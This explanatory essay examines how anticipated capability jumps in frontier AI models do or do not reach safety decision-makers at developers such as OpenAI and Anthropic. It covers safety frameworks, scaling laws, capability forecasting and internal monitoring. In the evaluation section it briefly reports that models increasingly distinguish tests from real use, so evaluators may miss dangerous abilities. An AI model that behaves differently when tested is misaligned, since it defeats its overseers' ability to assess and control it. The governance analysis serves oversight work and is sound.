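# How anticipated capability jumps fail to reach safety decisions inside AI developers

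## Who inside an AI developer sees a capability jump coming, and who decides what to do about it?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most new models are somewhat better than the ones before them, but occasionally there is a capability jump, a gain clearly larger than the recent trend would suggest. Jumps matter for safety because the developer designed its existing safeguards for weaker models. For example, a filter that was adequate for a model that could explain a software flaw may be inadequate for one that can find and exploit flaws unaided.

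Each large developer has published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary. The frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that the company designates in advance as requiring stronger safeguards.

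Employees may have reason to expect a capability jump long before anyone can measure it. Those who first expect it seldom have the authority to act, so their expectation can affect a decision only if it reaches someone who does.

### From plan to release

Heron is an imaginary model, the successor to one already on sale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Planning comes before all three, and it is the only stage at which everyone must rely entirely on predictions.

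At the planning stage, Heron is a budget and a set of design choices. The researchers behind it know how much computing power the run will use and whether it includes a "compute multiplier", an improvement in method that gives the results of a larger run with the same computing power. These are probably the best grounds for expecting a jump, and people outside the research group may know neither. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the developers' own industry body, research and assessment teams often work together to identify runs that may produce a jump. If the assessors expect a large advance, they can work out beforehand how the model might cause harm and recommend extra safeguards, closer monitoring or changes to the training data. This exchange between the teams is Heron's first handoff, a point where information must pass from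 one team or level to another. It is hard to say how reliably it happens, because the guide combines the practices of several companies without reporting how many do this or how early.

While Heron trains, the training team watches the loss curve, which plots how badly the model predicts text, and saves copies of it, known as checkpoints, along the way. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next fragment of text. If the curve falls faster than it did for earlier models, the training team is the first to know that Heron is better at predicting text.

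The team does not yet know what else Heron is better at. An early checkpoint can do badly on a benchmark because it has not been fine-tuned, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that nobody can reliably predict how a benchmark gain will carry over to real-world ability. Even so, a sharp break from the pattern of earlier generations is informative. In April 2025, some developers had begun to build dashboards that let staff follow such figures live, but this was not yet established practice. Without a dashboard, assessors learn about an odd curve when somebody on the training team thinks to mention it.

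Later in training, Heron attempts tasks with software tools and the developer rewards its successes, a method called reinforcement learning. Staff can now observe the model's behaviour, and security staff start to receive alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the safety, security and research teams together when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company's earlier monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs. It did not cover every run in which a model used tools, so only people who happened to be looking could notice odd behaviour in an uncovered run.

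Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before any public release. Engineers write code with Heron, and product teams try it on real work, sometimes with a few trusted customers. Outsiders may also see a model early. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI described giving external red teamers (people who try to provoke harmful behaviour) snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training over several months before deployment. A product manager who finds that Heron finishes in an hour what used to take a day has good evidence of a jump, but nobody is likely to record it as a safety finding.

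The evaluators run the formal tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with older models take days. Tests for a specific dangerous skill take a few days to a couple of weeks after the evaluators receive the version to be tested, and longer if the first results are worrying. Scores therefore tend to arrive late, when the product team may already have a launch date in mind. Scores can also be too low. Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability before release. When the developer releases Heron, it publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and the release decision, and users start to make their own discoveries about the model.

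Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 instead put safety staff first in this sequence. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that those who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". They were defending their own line of work, but they are probably right about misbehaviour that turns up in safety testing. The training team sees gains in raw capability earlier, but its main job is to make the model better. Other people are responsible for asking what somebody could do with the improvement.

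### Who decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the evaluators' results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, can do so without the group, and also appoints the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse.

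Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to see that the company carries out its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management with a say in who sits on the board. In April 2026, Anthropic formalized regular briefings for the Trust and authorized it to request outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which are written assessments of how much harm the models could cause given their safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Employees of both companies can also report a suspected breach of the framework, though this channel is better suited to reporting a broken rule than an unconfirmed expectation about a future model.

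Procedures of this kind have mostly centred on release. In September 2026 OpenAI extended them to training with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the safety argument, and senior leaders then review it. These leaders include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these measures in place.

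Many of these arrangements separate testers from decision-makers, for good reason. The Frontier Model Forum argues that separation lets technical experts weigh safety without direct pressure from the project. But it also means that evaluators' findings are condensed into a report for people who did not see the model at work, and what an evaluator suspects but cannot yet demonstrate can be lost in the process.

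At least one AI developer has a post for anticipating potential harms as capabilities advance. OpenAI was advertising for this role, head of preparedness, in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Eight months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders cannot easily establish even which team is responsible for this work.

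A forecast could change four decisions:

- whether to start or continue a training run
- whether to let staff and internal systems use the model
- whether to begin building stronger safeguards
- whether to release the model

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also stopped internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. In September it abandoned a release, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). The August measures show that a developer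 can halt training and internal activities, but they followed a security incident and preliminary test evidence, so they do not show that a forecast has ever been enough to make a developer do so.

A forecast is probably most useful to the people who build safeguards, because they need time. Its usefulness depends on whether the lead time, the interval between the warning and the event, is long enough to build the safeguards. For example, three weeks' notice is of little help if isolating the research network takes three months.

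### Forecasts, early signs and test results

A capability forecast is a prediction of what a future model will be able to do and when, such as "By March, Heron will be able to find unknown flaws in well-defended software." An early sign is something staff have already observed in training or testing that points to a new capability or behaviour, such as a half-trained Heron finding a flaw in the developer's own code without being asked to look for one. A test result is a score from a planned evaluation, such as Heron solving 70% of a set of hacking tasks when the developer had set 60% as the level for concern.

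Test results, early signs and forecasts carry different weight inside a company. There is usually a procedure for handling a test result. An early sign has an effect only if somebody notices it and thinks it worth reporting. Acting on a forecast depends on one person being willing to write down a guess and another being willing to spend money or delay a product because of it.

On August 7, 2026, after internal evaluations, OpenAI told Axios it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's framework. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests had led it to believe the model met that threshold. Neither statement was a forecast, since the model existed and staff had tested it. The uncertain evidence in August could still count because, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has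 treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This practice gives weight to inconclusive tests, but much less to predictions about models that nobody has trained yet.

Tests and forecasts are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Anthropic's first framework called for a safety margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that a reassuring result would also cover models some way beyond the one tested. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish this buffer, and that it had relied instead on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It judged the risk to be minimal at the time. A reassuring score in that area depended on a forecast of how capabilities would grow, which a reader who saw only the score would have missed.

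*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting for test results to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. But acting earlier means relying on a forecast that may be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum calls the science of capability prediction "nascent", and a developer that halts a training run because of a mistaken forecast loses time and money for nothing. How much weight a forecast deserves depends partly on how good forecasts are and partly on how long safeguards take to put in place.

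### Four explanations

When a capability jump arrives before the safeguards are ready, a lost warning is one of four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Invented example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Not foreseen | Everyone on the project expected Heron to be a modest improvement. | Internal predictions from the time that put the gain too low |
| Not passed on | A training engineer expected the jump and told only teammates. | A forecast in one team's records and no trace of it in the papers that went to the deciders |
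| No rule for acting on it | The safety group read the forecast, but its procedures began with a test score, so it waited. | A forecast in the deciders' papers and no procedure for using it |
| Known and overruled | The chief executive read the forecast and the advice to delay, and released Heron on schedule. | Minutes, messages or testimony showing that leaders weighed the warning and went ahead |

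The following sections sort each case by these four explanations, and some cases fit more than one. For example, an engineer may keep a forecast within the team because no rule would make use of it. The distinction matters because a better reporting channel would help that engineer's warning reach decision-makers, but it wouldn't help if the chief executive had already read the warning and not acted on it.

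Developers publish frameworks and system cards but almost never publish internal forecasts. When no forecast is on record, an outsider cannot tell whether nobody made one or whether somebody did and it went no further than a team meeting. OpenAI commits to publishing its test results, its reasoning for a major deployment, and any other context about the model's development that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". This commitment does not cover a forecast that never reached the people making the decision, because such a forecast could not have been decisive. What is known about internal forecasts comes mostly from sworn testimony, former employees and the occasional company post-mortem, and the people giving these accounts have their own reasons for what they include.

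## How well can a capability jump be foreseen?

A warning about a capability jump can get lost inside a company only if someone there could have foreseen the jump. A forecast can also be partly right. Staff may expect a much stronger model without knowing which skills will improve, or they may know which skill is coming but badly misjudge the year.

### From loss to skills

The firmest predictions concern loss. A scaling law is an equation that links loss to the resources spent on training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell along a smooth curve as computing power grew over many orders of magnitude. One common form of the curve is:

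L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how large the run, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate a, b and c from small runs. If b is 0.05, about the value Kaplan and colleagues found, using ten times the computing power removes roughly 11% of the loss above c.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known test of the method. OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after the large run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the final loss accurately. Its extrapolation of GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems was also close, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones. But OpenAI conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict.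 One task asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 answered almost everything correctly.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had already collected many skills that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. They called these skills "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often came from scoring methods that made gradual improvement look like a jump. For example, if a model must get all ten digits of a sum right to earn any credit, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time solves about 11% of the sums (0.8 to the power of ten), while one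 that gets each digit right 95% of the time solves about 60%.

Hacking tests show a similar pattern. ExploitBench gives models 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and counts how many of 16 steps towards a full attack each attempt completes. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model averaged 10.1 steps with prompting to keep trying, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.8. Complete exploits rose from 2 to 99. An evaluator who counted only Opus 4.8's complete exploits would have had almost no warning of this jump, but recording its partial progress would have given them something to extrapolate from.

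For safety purposes, this only partly settles the dispute. An attacker needs the whole exploit, so the measure that shows an abrupt jump may be the one that corresponds to harm. Some jumps also remain under continuous scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance level under such scoring until their loss fell below a certain value.

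### Predicting when a skill will appear

More recent work has tried to predict when a skill will appear during training. Much of it concerns induction, a simple skill in which a model recognizes a sequence from earlier in a text and copies what came next. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Predicting the formation of induction heads*, estimated its timing from the settings of the training run. Their equation gives the same estimate for every run with the same settings, although the actual timing varies between such runs.

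*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied those differences in 30 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The transformers varied only in their random starting point. In every run, induction appeared after the model had formed a component that uses the previous word fragment. The order in which the runs formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The median notice was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. The loss curve predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, when the skill was already arriving.

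Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs with different settings. The predicted interval contained the true date in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 in a new artificial language. But the rule failed when Howe designed a language in which the early component was useful for another reason. The component formed in all ten runs where induction was impossible, so the rule raised ten false alarms. Howe eliminated these by also requiring partial success at the copying task itself.

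Howe says explicitly that these results don't show the method works on frontier models. They cover one skill in tiny networks, and researchers already knew which component to look for. Nobody knows that for most dangerous skills. A developer also trains each frontier model only once, so it has no comparable runs for calibrating a forecast and no runs in which it deliberately blocked the skill. Even if these problems were solved, the warning would come during training, too late to affect the decision to start.

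### Extrapolating from earlier models

A developer can also forecast a new model's general ability by extending the trend in its previous models' scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026 but did not release generally, introduced an index for this purpose. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed.

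The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model gets an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50% on it, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as ability exceeds difficulty. Anthropic estimated these values from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has an ability score of 130.

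Later in April, Anthropic reported that a straight line fitted to the scores of eight earlier frontier models rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, which put it roughly five months ahead of trend. At the old pace, Anthropic would have reached that score in about September. This estimate is imprecise because the 95% interval that Anthropic gave in June for the model's score was more than six points wide, or about six months of ordinary progress.

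Anthropic also tested whether progress had accelerated by splitting the line at an earlier model and dividing the slope after the split by the slope before it. This "slope ratio" ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across three possible splits. With the split at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the split one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

The range is wide mainly because there is little data after the split. Anthropic counts only models that set a new high for the company, and Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview. Over two months, a one-point error in either score changes the annual slope by about six points. Mythos Preview's score was especially uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model properly. Anthropic added that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

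The next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, arrived in June, about two months after Mythos Preview. The steepest slope implied a gain of around 11 points in that time, and the old slope a little over 2. Anthropic measured 2.4. The error bars are several points wide, so the close match with the old slope is partly luck, but the result is strong evidence against the steepest extrapolation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

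Two months later, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, gave a different picture. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. The Mythos Preview jump may itself account for part of the acceleration, because a single step of 5.8 points in an otherwise normal year would raise the average pace by about 40%.

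Depending on which growth rate it accepts, a developer would plan for a model 13.6 points stronger in twelve months or, at 1.9 times that rate, almost 26 points stronger. The difference between those forecasts is about twice the size of the Mythos Preview jump. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If so, knowing how much computing power Anthropic was adding would not have been enough to predict the acceleration.

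Knowing what the researchers were working on might have been enough to foresee the jump. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to specific human research advances, whose details it keeps confidential. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, instead credited the model's greater size, pointing out that the smaller Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the earlier trend line. Under either explanation, some employees knew the cause of the jump before anyone could measure its effect. By February 24, when it made a first version available to staff, Anthropic had also noticed early signs in training that the model would be very capable.

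### Hacking skills

A general index cannot show which skills have improved most. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The uncertainties are too large to tell whether Mythos Preview's seven months is a bigger jump than the five months on Anthropic's general index.

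The seven-month figure applies to the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Some public comparisons had used an earlier checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. A team that tested the earlier checkpoint and expected the final version to be similar would have badly underestimated it.

Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI was less sure about models' ability to find new ones. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program. So two months after the announcement, outsiders still could not say exactly which hacking skill had jumped.

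Developers also cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities from what they trained it to do. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks, and thinks the model's hacking skills probably came from general improvement.

### How forecasters have done

People who forecast AI progress from outside the companies have often greatly underestimated it. In *AI Forecasting*, Steinhardt (2022) reviewed a contest in which paid forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, forecasters with strong track records had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%.

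The institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, is closer to the concerns of a safety team. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters about the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Most of the experts thought that no model would match a top team of virologists until after 2030. When the researchers had OpenAI's o3 tested, it already matched such a team, and it had been publicly available since April 2025. The study had identified the right skill to worry about, but most of the experts expected the jump at least five years too late.

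These examples don't show that forecasts always err on the low side. People tend to remember the questions on which AI surprised everyone. The straight line through Anthropic's earlier models also gave good forecasts for Opus 4.7 and for the gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

Some forecasts are also becoming impossible to score. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used the index to predict that Mythos Preview would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 40 hours. But the longest task in METR's test set took 30 hours, and very few took more than 16. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Without reliable measurements, nobody can tell which forecasters were right, so good forecasters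 have no way to earn decision-makers' trust.

### A surprise inside OpenAI

Outside forecasters cannot see what a company is working on, and the olympiad result suggests that many insiders cannot either. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems under contest conditions, enough for a gold medal. Noam Brown, one of the researchers involved, wrote on X that people at a frontier lab usually know what the best models can do months before the public. But he said this result came from new techniques and "was a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI". He credited a small team led by Alexander Wei, who had pursued an idea that few colleagues believed in.

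Wei had also been surprised, over a longer period. In 2021, Wei's doctoral adviser asked Wei to forecast AI's mathematical ability in July 2025. Wei guessed a score of 30% on a benchmark much easier than the olympiad, and thought other people's predictions were too optimistic.

Brown's post is good evidence that knowledge of a jump can be limited to a few people, even in a company full of experts. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge failed to reach senior leaders or safety staff, because Brown was celebrating a success and did not say whether they were among those surprised. The techniques were also so recent that there may have been little time to tell anyone.

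### Size, kind and date

| Jump | Size | Kind of skill | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Predictable for loss, and roughly for programming | Predictable in part; one task reversed its trend | Known to OpenAI, which scheduled the run |
| o3 on virology, 2025 | Underestimated by most experts | Foreseen, since a test for it existed | Missed by at least five years |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Expected by few people, even at OpenAI | Foreseen; Google DeepMind came within a point of gold in 2024 | Missed by most forecasters |
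| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Above trend, but with early signs in training | Foreseeable for exploiting flaws; unclear for finding them | About five months ahead of trend |

The kind of skill was usually the easiest part of a capability jump to foresee, though there may be exceptions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, doubted that Anthropic's biology tests would catch a step change in advance. The date was the hardest part for outsiders to foresee. Insiders had an advantage because a company chooses when to start a training run and how large to make it, but they could not infer from this when a particular skill would appear.

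A developer may therefore plausibly have failed to foresee that a particular skill would cross a particular threshold, as when complete exploits went from 2 to 99. It is much less plausible that it failed to foresee that its next model would be unusually strong. Anthropic's staff had grounds to expect this at least six weeks before they announced Mythos Preview, and the researchers behind the advance may have had them earlier. But a safety team can't work out from such a broad expectation which safeguard to build or how strong to make it.

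## What do safety frameworks require anyone to do with a forecast?

A forecast reliably informs a decision only if someone has to make it, someone with authority has to receive it, and the recipient then has to act. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) included all three requirements. Its 2025 replacement still attaches duties to forecasts but makes nobody responsible for producing them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a forecast covering the next few months, but version 3.0 (2026) dropped that requirement. Google DeepMind relies on tests meant to give early warning. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is the only one of these texts that calls for dates.

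| Framework | Who must make a forecast | Who must receive it | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | The Preparedness team | The Safety Advisory Group, company leaders and the board, every month | Have safeguards ready by the time a model reaches the forecast level |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Nobody in particular | Company leaders, if the Safety Advisory Group recommends long-term investments | Start on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold; protect a model during development if a forecast puts it at the Critical level |
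| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Whoever carries out a full assessment | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if deployment goes ahead | Treat the model as past a threshold if they cannot show that it is far enough below |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4, 2026 | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, though the Trust now gets briefings that cover model training | Delay development in one narrow case, when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors |
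| Google DeepMind | Nobody in particular; testers build an assumption about progress into their alarms | Internal governance bodies, once an alarm goes off | Prepare a response |
| EU Code of Practice | Each developer that signs | The EU's AI Office | Justify the estimate |

### OpenAI's forecasting team

In 2023 OpenAI planned to forecast risks early enough to take measures such as hardening security. Its Preparedness team was responsible for this forecasting and for research on how dangerous capabilities grow as models get larger. The team had to issue an "early warning" when the evidence justified one. It also had to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, company leaders and the board, who could change how often they received it.

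Suppose the team had forecast in January that Heron, the imaginary model, would reach "high" cybersecurity risk in June. Everyone with the power to act on the forecast would have received it in the monthly report. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group could have sent the leaders draft next steps, such as speeding up security work. By June, OpenAI would have had to harden its security against theft of the model. It could not have released Heron until safeguards had brought the remaining risk down to "medium". If the forecast had been for "critical" risk, OpenAI would have needed sufficient safeguards by the time Heron reached that level in development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

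In its 2023 framework, OpenAI also committed to testing for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is a measure of progress that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. A breakthrough is one of the best reasons to expect a jump, and researchers usually know about it before it has produced a finished model, so the second condition gave them a direct way to alert the evaluators.

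OpenAI did not define how probable an outcome had to be before it counted as forecast, so a 30% chance that Heron would reach high risk in June might have triggered a great deal of work or none. The deadline was the moment when the model reached that level, so a team that expected this three months later than it happened could have kept to its plan and still missed the deadline.

OpenAI replaced this framework in April 2025 but kept several duties that depend on looking ahead, including one that is more direct than anything in the 2023 text. If a covered system appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. If its "forecasts and threat models" point to a severe risk before release, it will also apply the framework to a version of the model still in development. Models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level require extra safeguards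 during development. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend long-term investments that forecasts suggest upcoming models will need.

But no team now has the job of forecasting, and the monthly report is gone. The new text refers to "our forecasts" without identifying who makes them. Testing depends mainly on planned deployments, and a breakthrough in method no longer triggers it. Under these rules, a training engineer who expects Heron to be a jump has no duty to write that down and no designated colleague to send it to. The company does have a rule for acting on the information if the engineer tells someone.

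The change also makes failures harder to trace, because the 2025 framework may leave no document showing whether anyone predicted an unexpected jump. Under the 2023 framework, the monthly reports should have shown this.

OpenAI listed twelve key changes in the new version. The list included the lower priority given to safety drills, but not the removal of the forecasting duty or the monthly report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI stopped forecasting or only stopped promising to. The omission is odd because one of the company's stated reasons for the rewrite was that stronger models would require "a new level of planning and coordination across the company".

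In OpenAI's framework, a capability milestone partly replaces a forecast. A model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. OpenAI reasoned that the next level, Critical, would require such extensive safety and security work that the company would need to have made significant progress on it by the time a model reached High. This arrangement doesn't require anyone to predict a date, but it assumes that models will take long enough to get from High to Critical for OpenAI to finish the work. A capability jump could make that assumption false.

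*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, credited OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how much assurance safeguards must provide. The duty to start work when a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold is also vague, because OpenAI could read "likely" as 51% or as 90%.

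OpenAI published a second document in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU Code. It did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In 2025, OpenAI had said it expected to revise the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, for which it had not yet specified safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the revision was under way that August, after the Astra model had come close to that level in cybersecurity. When OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra had met the threshold, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

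The expectation that the revision would come first was a forecast about timing, and nobody had a formal duty to check it as Astra developed. The finding that prompted action in August came from tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited evaluations from "the past few days" and expert assessments, and dated the company's conclusion to the night before publication.

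### Anthropic's short-range forecast

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic used a preliminary check to decide which models needed a full assessment. A model needed one if it had improved at least fourfold in effective compute on automated tests in risky fields, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A fourfold gain means the model performs as well as the earlier one would have with four times the training compute.

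How soon a model reaches a fourfold gain depends on the pace of progress. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains an example in which computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. At that rate, a fourfold gain takes about 7.6 months:

12 × ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 7.6

The six-month condition would therefore apply first. If progress were twice as fast, the gain over a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9), and a fourfold gain would take only 3.8 months. So the fourfold condition brings tests forward when progress speeds up, but only after the gain has shown up in a model. A researcher who expected a jump could not trigger a full assessment on that basis. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order one at any time, including in response to a forecast, but did not have to.

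Once a full assessment had begun, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless outside techniques for improving models advanced surprisingly fast. To do so, it needed test results, an account of how people might misuse the model, evidence that testers had tried hard enough to bring out its abilities, and "informal forecasts" of how much the model's results might improve before the next full round of tests.

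The forecast could therefore affect the outcome. Suppose Heron solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks and the level for concern is 60%. If the evaluators expect better prompting and fine-tuning to add 12 points before the next round, they can hardly argue that Heron is safely below the threshold. If Anthropic could not make that argument, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards. The burden of proof was on the people who wanted to keep the existing safeguards, so a forecast that the model would cross the threshold counted against them even if it was uncertain.

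The findings went into a Capability Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision. If they chose to deploy the model, they first had to share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is the only rule the two companies have adopted since 2024 that linked a required forecast to specific decision-makers and a consequence.

However, the forecast covered only the model that Anthropic had just tested, not a successor still being planned. It also extended only to the next round of testing, which the six-month condition normally put no more than half a year away. Anthropic had little confidence in these forecasts. In a footnote, it said it would try to improve them "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that in 2025 they could not be.

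Anthropic relied on measurement for models in training. If it had a model that needed stronger security than it could yet provide, it would not train another that was at least as capable. Staff would compare the two models during training and pause the run if the new one caught up. Anthropic promised to prepare employees for possible pauses. This is a sensible way to use early signs, but the company would have to interrupt a run it had already started.

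Anthropic also used a milestone much like OpenAI's. Before testing whether a model could automate AI research, it checked for the lesser ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have its stronger security standard in place, or nearly so, by the time a model could do that.

The informal forecast was the part Anthropic kept of a more ambitious idea in its first policy, a sixfold safety margin. It dropped the margin in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not "mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large the margin should be. Capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but Anthropic added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" in future.

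### What replaced it

Version 3.0 has no forecasting clause. It took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic gave its staff a first version of Mythos Preview. So Anthropic's duty to forecast ended just as progress became less smooth, which is when it had thought better predictions might be needed.

There is no evidence that the two events were connected. Anthropic attributed the rewrite to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may be no safer. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do whatever its competitors did from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

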